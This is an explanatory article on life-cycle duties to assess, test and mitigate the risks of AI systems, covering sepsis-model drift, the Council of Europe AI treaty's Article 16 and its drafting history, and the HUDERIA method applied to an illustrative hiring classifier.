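# Duties to assess, test and reduce the risks of AI systems across their life cycle

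## What a life-cycle risk duty is and where the idea comes from

A life-cycle risk duty is a legal or official requirement to work out what harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do, to reduce that harm, and to repeat both steps for as long as the system is in use. Since 2019 governments have written such duties into a Council of Europe treaty, the European Union's AI Act, rules for their own agencies, and several state and city laws. The details differ widely, but these duties usually require an assessment and a test before first use, followed by monitoring, record-keeping and a new assessment when something important changes.

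The repetition is needed because an AI system can become riskier after release even if its software doesn't change. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool from the US health-records company Epic Systems. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020.

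Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even when an alert was correct, hospitals had mostly designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and those responses may not suit patients with a viral disease. Epic released the model in 2018, before the disease existed, so no check at launch could have covered it.

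A model's performance also depends on where it is used and how people work there. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At that level of detection, 13% of flagged encounters at Michigan were true cases, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. The researchers advise each institution to validate the model on its own patients. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

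Many hospitals also let staff mute alerts for a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulates this practice at one regional health system, using a version of the model without local tuning. Muting lowered the model's score to 0.53 on a measure of how well it separates future sepsis patients from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. Early false alarms probably led to muting that silenced later alerts, closer to the onset of sepsis.

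Vela and colleagues examined 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields and found that performance declined over time in 91% of them, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, which adds that the figure does not predict how many medical tools will get worse. Decline is still a risk to watch for, but the traditional approach to medical devices, with one thorough validation before sale and periodic checks afterwards, assumes a fairly stable product. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* presents evidence that adaptive clinical AI does not fit that assumption.

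### The basic terms

The *life cycle* of an AI system runs from the first plan to the day its owner switches it off. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, gives eight example stages in the explanatory report to its AI treaty:

1. planning and design
2. data collection and processing
3. development, including building a model or fine-tuning an existing one
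4. testing, verification and validation
5. supply, or making the system available
6. deployment
7. operation and monitoring
8. retirement

These stages often overlap or repeat, and may start again when the system or its intended use changes substantially. On this view, an initial assessment is critical but only a first step.

A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its own work. Epic is the provider of the sepsis model and each hospital is a deployer. The split matters because neither side sees the whole risk. Epic chose the model's design, but a hospital decides whether staff can mute the alerts. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that deployers may not recognise how the risks of their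 particular use differ from those the developer had in mind.

Several other terms come from product safety. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard usually called ISO 14971, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of *harm*, and harm as injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. In the hospital, an unreliable alert is a hazard and a patient's death from late treatment is a harm. AI laws generally define harm more broadly to include discrimination, loss of privacy or the wrongful refusal of a benefit.

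*Risk* is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Severity* depends on how serious the harm is (scale), how many people it affects and for how long (scope), and whether anyone can undo it (reversibility). A *mitigation* is a measure that prevents a harm or makes it less likely or less severe, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains afterwards. Mitigations can create risks of their own. For example, if a hospital raises the alert threshold on a system that detects sepsis, its nurses get fewer false alarms but the system misses more cases. An *impact assessment* is a written study of how a system may affect people, including its risks, mitigations and residual risk. Its authors complete it before the system is used and update it afterwards.

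### Why a single risk score can mislead

Many organisations rank risks by multiplying probability by severity. The invented figures below, for one hospital ward over one year, show how this method can go wrong.

| Harm | Probability | Severity (0–100) | Product | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lose time to false alarms | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| A patient takes unnecessary antibiotics | 30% | 10 | 3.0 | Usually |
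| A patient dies because an alert came too late | 1% | 100 | 1.0 | No |

The death ranks last, behind wasted staff time, partly because the severity scale rates a death as exactly ten times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics. Nobody can check that ratio. If the hospital scored a death at 1,000, the product would be 10 and the death would rank first. The probability is also uncertain. The death would rank above the antibiotics if its true probability exceeded 3%, and even fifty years of ward records could fail to distinguish 1% a year from 3%. An assessor who keeps only the column of products also loses the fact that a death is permanent.

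The standard definitions don't require this arithmetic. ISO 14971 refers to a "combination" of probability and severity, and NIST to a "composite measure". The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists severity, probability, duration and reversibility as separate factors for an assessment to consider. An organisation can therefore set a rule that any irreversible harm above a certain severity needs treatment, whatever the product of its probability and severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the same framework, has a roughly similar rule that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risks sufficiently. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote separate guidance to go with the NIST framework, covering risks with catastrophic consequences for society.

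### Two forms of proportionality

Assessment takes money and staff time, so lawmakers try to match the burden to the severity and probability of the harm. This principle, *proportionality*, can apply to coverage (which systems need an assessment) or depth (how thorough the assessment must be). The EU AI Act relies heavily on coverage, since its fullest requirements apply only to listed uses and regulated products. NIST's guidance is mostly about depth, and calls for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process for the highest risks in a given context.

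The Council of Europe's explanatory report leaves room for both. States may define risk categories in regulation, give the assessment to the organisations that build and use AI, or combine the two. They may limit the organisations' duty to certain categories of system, and they may adjust the paperwork to what different kinds of company can manage. Sector regulators can add tiers of their own. The US bank supervisor OCC (2026), for example, gives its examiners an illustrative method for sorting banks' AI uses by risk. (The document calls the technology "super intelligence". A presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt that name, and Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, notes that it left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.)

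Mistakes about coverage are probably more dangerous than mistakes about depth. An assessment that is too shallow may still find a problem, but nobody has a duty to assess a system that falls outside the law's coverage. Coverage can also change during use. A town council might install a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, which few laws would treat as high-risk. If staff then start using it to decide who qualifies for housing, the risk is much greater and the classification made at purchase is out of date.

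### Four older practices

Legislators based AI risk duties largely on existing models. The oldest of the four main ones is **environmental impact assessment**. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the expected effects, the alternatives, and any irreversible commitment of resources. This practice is the source of the written study before a decision, public comment on that study, and a short preliminary study to find out whether a project needs the full one. A well-known limit is that the Act prescribes a process and not a result, as the US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* in 1989. An agency that has properly studied the damage may still go ahead. AI impact assessments raise the same question of whether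 a bad finding obliges anyone to stop.

**Product-safety risk management** goes further towards requiring action. Its methods developed alongside the aviation and aerospace industries and concern about the safety of nuclear power plants, according to BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. After production, the manufacturer collects and reviews information about the device in use and acts on anything relevant to safety. This loop is the closest precursor to the life-cycle duty. The standard also requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't fix acceptable levels, so two careful companies can follow it and accept different levels of risk.

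The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, brought the impact assessment into computing. Article 35 requires a **data protection impact assessment** before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe the processing, justify its necessity and proportionality, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. Where appropriate, it must seek the views of the people concerned, and where necessary, it must review the assessment when the risk changes. If the risk would stay high without further measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The high-risk trigger and the focus on rights as well as physical safety both carried over into AI law. The GDPR duty falls on the organisation that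 decides why and how to process the data, which for an AI system is often the deployer.

**Human rights due diligence** comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Companies should identify their actual and potential effects on human rights, act on the findings, track whether the action worked, and communicate what they have done. They should do this continuously, because the risks change as their operations do. They should assess risk from the standpoint of the person harmed, whereas ordinary corporate risk management starts from the cost to the company. The Guiding Principles are also the source of the three-part test of severity: scale, scope and whether a remedy is possible. When a company cannot deal with everything at once, it should first address the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible.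 This order avoids the problem in the table above.

These traditions sometimes conflict. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer weigh a residual risk against the expected medical benefit, which is often reasonable when the same patient bears the risk and receives the benefit. Under the Guiding Principles, good done elsewhere does not offset a failure to respect someone's rights. An AI system that speeds up benefit payments for thousands of people but wrongly accuses a few of fraud could look acceptable under the first approach and unacceptable under the second. A law that borrows from both needs a way to decide such cases, and many such laws leave the decision to the organisation doing the assessment.

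### Binding law and voluntary frameworks

Binding law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. The AI Act applies directly to companies and public bodies, whereas the Council of Europe treaty binds the states that ratify it, and those states may adopt new measures or rely on existing ones to comply. A voluntary framework has no legal force of its own, even if it is worded like law. ISO 14971, for example, uses "shall" throughout, but the word marks what an organisation must do to comply with the standard. An organisation may ignore the standard unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

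The NIST framework is the best-known voluntary text for AI. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* overview in the agency's resource centre. The framework groups the work of managing risk into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility. Under "map", it establishes a system's context and identifies what could go wrong. Under "measure", it analyses and tracks those risks, and under "manage", it prioritises and acts on them. Governance applies throughout, while the other functions can apply to a particular system at a particular stage.

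NIST released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. According to NIST's page on the framework, it is now being revised, and in April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a supplement on critical infrastructure. The framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. NIST also acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself provide the incentives or accountability that effective risk management needs, which is the main argument for binding law. The argument for voluntary guidance is that it can suit organisations of any size and is easier to revise, which helps when technology changes faster than the law.

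ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023, is also voluntary. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. *TRIAGE* describes the standard as contributing defined accountability, documentation and triggers for corrective action to monitoring after deployment. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, whereas NIST offers no certificate for its framework. A customer can therefore require certification in a contract, which binds the supplier to the standard without any legislation. The certificate covers how the organisation is run, so a certified hospital could still be using a sepsis model that performs badly on its own patients.

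## The Council of Europe treaty: seven duties in one article

The Council of Europe's AI treaty sets out the whole duty to manage risks across the life cycle of AI systems in a single article, Article 16. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for short (Council of Europe, 2024), opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is not yet in force, because only the European Union has ratified it.

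Article 16 begins "Each Party shall", so its duties fall on states. A hospital or a software company owes nothing under it until a government passes the duty on, by law or by an instruction to its own agencies. The Council of Europe's explanatory report, which came out with the treaty, covers Article 16 in paragraphs 105 to 112. It is the best available guide to what the drafters meant, though it isn't an authoritative interpretation. The drafters worked in a committee with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

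Under paragraph 1 of the article, each state must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike product-safety law, the paragraph does not cover a faulty program that damages a company's machines unless someone's rights suffer. But it can go further than product-safety law by covering a system that spreads false information about an election, even if nobody is hurt. States must consider both actual and potential harm. They must also take account of the treaty's general principles, such as human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and privacy.

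The drafters wanted these assessments to follow a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria", but the treaty doesn't contain one. The Council of Europe has since published a method called HUDERIA, which no state has to use.

### The seven elements

Paragraph 2 lists what the measures must do. Suppose a city in a country that has joined the treaty wants to use an AI system to rank applicants for public housing.

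The country's measures must take account of a system's *context and intended use*. Ranking software may do little harm when a city uses it to sort repair requests, and much more when the city uses it to decide which family waits another year for a home. The explanatory report treats this element as the main source of flexibility for states. Elsewhere it calls on states to consider the broader context, including imbalances of power that could widen existing inequalities. People who apply for public housing often have nowhere else to go, so a mistake harms them more than it would harm a shop's customer. The element covers only intended use, and the article doesn't mention foreseeable misuse.

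States must also take account of the *severity and probability* of potential impacts. Duration and reversibility appear only in the explanatory report, which calls them "very important". A family can regain its place in the housing queue after a week, but if it becomes homeless, some of the effects may be permanent. A state could read "severity" to include reversibility, as the UN Guiding Principles do, but the binding text doesn't require it to.

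The drafters also allow an assessment to consider environmental effects and the expected benefits for society, but they offer no rule for weighing those benefits against a violation of one person's rights.

The third element is the *perspectives of relevant stakeholders*, in particular people whose rights the system may affect. States must consider these perspectives "where appropriate", and the explanatory report adds "to the extent practicable". The report also extends the group to outside technical experts and civil society. Considering a perspective is a weaker duty than consulting the person who holds it. The city could arguably satisfy the text by holding meetings with housing applicants, or by having its officials read a charity's study of homelessness.

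The measures must *apply iteratively* throughout the life cycle. In the drafters' view, an assessor should watch for changes in the conditions of use as well as in the system. Hospitals had this problem when the pandemic changed their mix of patients. Similarly, if rents rose sharply and twice as many people applied for housing, the city's original assessment might no longer hold. But the treaty sets no schedule for repeating an assessment, and the only event it names is a significant modification, which calls for a new test.

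*Monitoring* is the only element on which the commentary to Article 16 adds nothing specific. But under the treaty the monitoring has to cover both possible and actual harm to people's rights, to democracy and to the rule of law, so a city that tracked only how often its software crashed would fall short. It would need to know, for example, whether disabled applicants were dropping down the list, or how many decisions applicants had successfully appealed. Each state decides whether the provider or the deployer must collect such figures.

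*Documentation* must cover the risks, the actual and potential impacts, and the approach to managing them. The explanatory report adds that organisations should also keep technical records and update both regularly. Where appropriate, the documentation "may include public reporting of adverse impacts". Records matter most when somebody challenges a decision, and for systems that could significantly affect human rights, Article 14 separately requires states to have measures that give affected people enough information to do so and a way to complain to a competent authority.

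The last element is *testing*, which states must require "where appropriate" before a system is first made available for use and again when it is significantly modified. According to the drafters, testing may include giving independent auditors access to aspects of the system. An auditor could then check the housing ranking without relying on the supplier's word, but each state decides whether to require such access. The treaty doesn't set a pass mark or define a significant modification. Adding applicants' debt records to the ranking would probably count as one, while a routine security update probably would not.

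Article 3 exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A trial that moved real applicants up or down the queue would therefore fall under the treaty.

### Acting on the findings

Paragraph 3 covers what happens after an assessment or complaint reveals a problem. States must have measures that "seek to ensure" that adverse impacts are "adequately addressed". Organisations should document both the impacts and their response, and use these records in later risk management. Paragraph 3 goes further than the US National Environmental Policy Act, which imposes a purely procedural duty.

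Paragraph 3 still imposes a duty to try to deal with harm. If the city found that its system ranked disabled applicants lower for no good reason, the paragraph would require some arrangement for dealing with that. It would not settle whether the city had to switch the system off in the meantime, though national discrimination law might.

Paragraph 4 requires a state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban "or other appropriate measures" for any use of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state decides both whether a use is incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or something milder. A government that never finds a use incompatible therefore has very little to do under this paragraph.

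The explanatory report reserves moratoria and bans for unacceptable risks, and suggests that a state first check whether the risk can be mitigated. A ban should come with a review procedure, so that the state can lift it if the risk falls or a new safeguard appears. The report also notes the importance of public consultation on such measures.

### What states can decide for themselves

The words "adopt or maintain", which recur throughout the treaty, let a state rely on laws it already has, such as data protection or discrimination law. The drafters accept that old and new measures "may be equally sufficient". The drafters also count official guidance, circulars and court decisions as measures, as well as legislation.

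Paragraph 2 gives states further discretion. They grade their measures "as appropriate", and a similar qualifier applies to stakeholders' perspectives and to testing. The other five elements have no such qualifier of their own. A state that required no testing could therefore argue that testing wasn't appropriate, but a state with no arrangement at all for monitoring or documentation would struggle to show that it complied.

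States also choose who assesses the systems. If a national regulator sets the conditions for every city, its rules treat all applicants alike but can miss a fault in one city's data. A city that assesses its own system is better placed to find that fault, but it may have reasons not to check thoroughly.

The most disputed choice concerns private companies. Under Article 3, a state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, it must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's main chapters (II to VI) to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. According to the explanatory report, new legislation isn't always necessary and voluntary measures can count. For example, the full treaty applies to a firm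 that ranks housing applicants for a city, but if the firm sells the same software to private landlords, its duties depend on the country's choice.

Two countries have declared their choice so far, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Norway will apply the chapters to private companies, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU has also filed a declaration. The remaining signatories can decide when they ratify, and any party may change its declaration later.

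A state also does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whoever carries them out, but those activities must still comply with international human rights law. The treaty still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. It does not cover national defence, in line with the Council of Europe's founding statute.

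### Who checks

Each state must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance. The body must act independently and impartially, and have the powers, expertise and resources for the job. It can be an existing regulator, and the drafters accept that it may sit inside a government department.

Internationally, the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and the treaty gives it no power to fine states or hear complaints from individuals. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it only when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the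 organisation's Committee of Ministers requests a meeting.

### How the wording changed

The treaty began as a much stricter text. In June 2022 the chair of the negotiating committee proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022), which covered public and private actors alike. States would have had to base their risk assessments on a common model in an appendix, although the appendix was still empty. They would also have had to require providers and users (the draft's word for deployers) of systems with significant risks to take all necessary preventive measures and keep records. The draft would have banned several practices, including social scoring that decides access to essential services and leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people or infer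 their emotions.

Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) no longer included the appendix or the list of bans. It required states to give providers and users "effective guidance" on assessing risk. States still had to ensure that those organisations applied mitigations and kept records.

The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped that separate duty in July 2023 and introduced a list of eight elements close to the final seven. The list included duration and reversibility, and required organisations to publish information about their risk work where appropriate. The Council of Europe's December draft (2023) kept the list, but the whole article was in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not agreed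 on.

| Version | Assessment | Testing | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Common model in an appendix | No specific duty before first use | Listed practices banned, others possible |
| January 2023 | Guidance from each state | No specific duty before first use | Each state must make them possible |
| July and December 2023 | State measures with eight elements | Before first use, if appropriate | Each state must create a mechanism for bans or other measures |
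| March 2024 | State measures that "should" have seven elements | Before first use and after significant modification, where appropriate | Each state must assess the need |
| Adopted text, May 2024 | State measures that must have the seven elements | As in March 2024 | As in March 2024 |

Most of the remaining changes came in the last round of talks. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights* (2024), which ministers sent to the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly that spring, refers to probability instead of duration and reversibility. It also drops the publication requirement and replaces a duty to "integrate" the perspective of stakeholders with a duty to "consider" it where appropriate.

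Some of the changes strengthened the text. Negotiators added testing after significant modification, without which a provider could test a system once and then rebuild it without testing it again. They also removed the word "should", which in the March version introduced the seven things the measures were to do. On an ordinary reading, the "shall" at the start of the paragraph now governs the whole list, which turns the seven recommendations into obligations. States' negotiating positions are not public, so it is hard to know who asked for which change.

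### Is the duty too weak to enforce?

Well before the talks ended, civil society groups objected to their direction. *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*, a joint statement published by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, opposed blanket exemptions for national security and defence. In April 2024, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) presented a last set of recommendations from non-governmental organisations in *CoE and AI Convention*, which criticised "blanket exemptions and weak language" in its title.

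The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2024), made up of members of national parliaments, supported the treaty but called for binding rules on both state and private actors. Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application* records the Assembly's regret that the draft covered companies less fully than public bodies. The Assembly also urged member states to apply the treaty to companies in full. Ministers adopted the text a month later with no material change to the rules on private companies.

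Enforcement is difficult mostly because a breach is hard to prove. Suppose a country requires no testing of housing systems and the city's ranking turns out to be badly wrong. A critic would have to show that testing was "appropriate" for such systems. The government could reply that its discrimination law and a circular to city officials were enough, and no international body could overrule it.

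The drafters give three reasons for the flexibility. They assume that states are best placed to make regulatory choices, because legal systems differ and AI has a very wide range of uses. They want the burden to match the risk. They also want the text to stay relevant as technology changes rapidly, and a detailed list of tests might become outdated.

Their best argument is that the treaty lets states choose the means but not the result. Article 4 requires AI activities to be consistent with a state's existing human rights obligations, and the explanatory report calls this an "obligation of result". If the city's system discriminates unlawfully, the country can't excuse itself by pointing to a well-kept risk file. In the Council of Europe's member states, the victim may eventually be able to take the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

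That answer works better for harm that has already happened. Article 16 is meant to prevent harm, and a court judgment does little for a family that has already spent years without a home. The argument is also weaker for private companies, where a state may rely on voluntary measures, and for countries outside the European Court's jurisdiction. So the critics are probably right that Article 16 would be hard to enforce on its own. Its effect will depend on the national laws states use to carry it out, and a government with no such laws could do fairly little and still claim to comply.

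### Signatures and ratification

Signing the treaty signals that a state intends to join, and ratifying it commits the state. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council of Europe, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

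The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including three from members. No EU country has signed separately, so at present those three would have to come from European countries outside the EU. Switzerland is one candidate. Its path to ratification was on the agenda of a September 2026 conference in Zurich, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

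The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. For example, a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027. Until then, Article 16 binds nobody, including the EU.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, during a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). In its declaration on private actors, the EU undertook to apply Chapters II to VI to those who place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It will do so by implementing the AI Act, and said other EU law may contribute. Companies in the EU will probably notice little difference, since the AI Act is already law. But the EU will have to rely on lighter provisions of the Act, or on other laws such as the GDPR, for the many private systems outside the Act's fullest requirements.

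## The Council of Europe's assessment method, worked through on a hiring tool

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the core text, which the Council's AI committee adopted in November 2024, with a first set of supporting resources. Public bodies and companies can use the method, but nobody has to. States that join the treaty may adopt it, adapt it or choose another, provided they meet their duties under Article 16.

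The method has four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** The assessors collect facts about the system and its setting, make a first estimate of the risks, and decide how much more work the system needs.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** They find out what the people affected know and think.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** They study each harm in detail and rate it again.
4. **Mitigation plan.** They decide what to do about each harm and who will do it.

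The organisation then carries out an iterative review, repeating the work when the system or its surroundings change. It may change the order of the elements or use only some of them.

One of the publication's examples is a regional employment agency that uses a machine-learning classifier to filter and rank about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public-sector contracts. The example is only one sentence long, so every other detail below, including the test results, is invented for illustration. Suppose the agency's staff currently read every application, which takes three weeks per hiring round. A supplier offers a classifier, trained on ten years of the agency's records, that predicts who will complete a contract. Staff would read only the top-ranked half, so about 5,000 applications a year would go unread.

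### Scoping and risk factors

A team with legal, technical and hiring expertise first writes down the system's purpose, its data, the degree of human involvement, the people it may affect, and who is responsible for what. The supplier is the provider and the agency is the deployer. This step can already expose a problem, such as a contract that doesn't specify which of them must test for bias.

The team then looks for *risk factors*, which are conditions linked to a higher chance of harm that don't necessarily cause it. The Council of Europe has published three lists of questions to help with this, Resources A, B and C.

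Resources A covers the setting where an organisation will use the system. Hiring isn't a safety-critical sector, but a recruitment tool can still do serious harm to vulnerable groups. The team should also ask whether the sector has a history of discrimination that the training data could carry forward. In this case, the agency's managers used to favour people with unbroken careers.

Resources B covers design and development. One risk it covers is hidden proxies, data that stand in for a protected characteristic. A career gap may reflect childbirth, caring for a relative or illness, so a classifier that penalises gaps can disadvantage women and disabled people even without data on sex or disability. Another risk is measuring only overall accuracy, because a classifier can be right about most applicants and still reject qualified people from one group far too often.

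Resources C covers deployment, including staff training and how much the system's output determines the decision. It warns of an "illusory" sense of human oversight. The agency's staff could in principle overrule the classifier, but they can't spot mistakes in applications they don't open.

To map these factors to possible harms, the team can use Resources E, which describes 17 areas of concern, and Resources F, which matches them to sectors. For employment in public administration, Resources F lists six areas. They include equality, privacy, labour rights and, less obviously, freedom of association, which is relevant because an application may reveal that someone belongs to a trade union.

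### Rating the harms

For each harm and each affected group, the team considers scale, scope, reversibility and probability. HUDERIA has no fixed labels for these ratings, so the table below uses those proposed by Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI*. They wrote it at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as the original proposal for HUDERIA.

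| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier filters out qualified people with career gaps | Critical, if it excludes the same people for years | 2,000 applicants a year have such gaps | Low: they lose income | Possible |
| A leak exposes health details in applications | Critical | All 10,000 a year | Very low: nobody can make the details secret again | Unlikely |
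| Applicants cannot find out why they failed | Moderate or minor | 5,000 a year | High: the agency can explain later | Very likely |

These are first estimates, based on documents and desk research. Duration matters here because someone who applies every few months would face the same flaw each time.

### Triage and the zero questions

The assessment can end after triage if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, or would affect them only trivially. It also ends if the agency rejects the system as incompatible with human rights. If serious harm is possible, the agency has reason to continue, and the second and third elements matter most. The Council of Europe sets no threshold for any of these outcomes.

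Triage also includes six "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all. The agency might answer them as follows:

- **Is AI appropriate, compared with existing methods?** A simple check for required certificates would carry much less risk, if it removed enough applications.
- **Will the system meet the deployer's needs?** The agency wants people who will do the job well, but the classifier predicts only who will finish the contract.
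- **Will the effects be equitable across groups?** Probably not for people with career gaps.
- **Are the data good enough?** The records cover only people the agency placed, so they contain nothing about how rejected applicants would have done.
- **Are there enough staff and money to manage the risks?** The agency has one data analyst.
- **How could someone misuse the system?** Managers might later use the scores to decide who gets a place on a training course.

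These answers would give the agency good reason to try the certificate check first. Suppose it does, finds that the check removes very few applications, and continues the assessment without committing to the classifier.

The zero questions help the agency judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Such weighing is hard to reconcile with human rights law, so triage includes a separate test of whether the use is incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If the classifier discriminates unlawfully, shorter hiring rounds can't justify using it. But the agency answers all these questions itself, and HUDERIA doesn't require an outside check. An agency that has already signed a contract with the supplier has a reason to answer in the tool's favour.

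### Whom to consult, and how

Under the final method, the agency may decide not to consult anyone. The original proposal by Leslie and colleagues was stricter and required at least consultation with affected people and relevant organisations, even for a project with no identified harms.

If the agency consults, it first identifies who has a stake. It should think especially about people who face a disproportionate risk, are particularly vulnerable to harm, or have little say over the system. Here that includes parents returning to work, disabled applicants and people with poor internet access. The agency's own staff also have a stake, because they will have to work with the rankings.

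The team then reflects on how its own background limits what it can see, a step called *positionality reflection*. A team of managers with permanent jobs and unbroken careers might see a two-year gap in employment as a warning sign, though such gaps are ordinary for many applicants.

Next, the agency decides how much influence to offer. Leslie and colleagues describe four levels. An organisation can *inform* people of its decisions, *consult* them on topics it has chosen, *partner* with them by sharing decisions, or *empower* them to make decisions themselves. They also compare methods of engagement, including these:

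| Method | Level | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular letters | Inform | Reach people without internet access | Slow |
| Online survey | Consult | Cheap and easy to send widely | Misses people who are offline, and fixed questions can limit the answers |
| Phone interview | Consult | People can raise concerns more openly | Misses people who rarely use a phone |
| Focus group | Consult or partner | Can reveal problems the team hadn't thought of | Peer pressure and unequal power among participants |
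| Citizens' jury of 12 to 24 people | Inform, partner or empower | Studies one clear question for two to seven days | A small group may not represent the public |

Leslie and colleagues add the rule that a method from a lower level cannot replace one from the level the organisation has chosen. If the agency promises to share decisions, an online survey isn't enough. The agency might hold focus groups with applicants, a carers' charity and a trade union, and agree beforehand that they can change the design. The charity could speak for any applicants who fear that criticism will hurt their chances of work.

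### The detailed assessment

In the third element, the team works out how each harm could happen, looks for harms it missed, and rates all of them again. Suppose the focus groups report that most career gaps come from childcare or illness. The agency then runs the classifier on 1,000 old applications. Of the 200 applicants with a gap of more than a year, 60 (30%) reach the top half, compared with 440 (55%) of the other 800.

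HUDERIA uses the term *level of exposure* for the proportion of a group that suffers a harm. In the test, staff would never read the applications of 70% of people with career gaps, compared with 45% of everyone else. If both groups had the same chance of reaching the top half, another 40 people with gaps would do so. With 10,000 applicants a year, that would be about 400 more people annually.

The difference alone doesn't prove discrimination, because people with gaps might be less qualified on average. So staff read the 140 applications that the classifier filtered out and find that 90 meet the contract's requirements. The team raises the probability of this harm from "possible" to "likely".

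The team should also consider what happens when several systems operate together. If every employment agency in the country bought the same classifier, a person it ranked low could lose access to this kind of work everywhere. A team that assessed only one agency's system could easily miss that.

### Avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate

The mitigation plan follows an order of preference known as the *mitigation hierarchy*. The agency should first try to **avoid** the harm by changing the system or using it differently. For example, staff could read every application and use the classifier only to decide which to read first. Deleting career gaps from the data would be a weaker solution, because the classifier might infer them from other details, such as age and years of experience.

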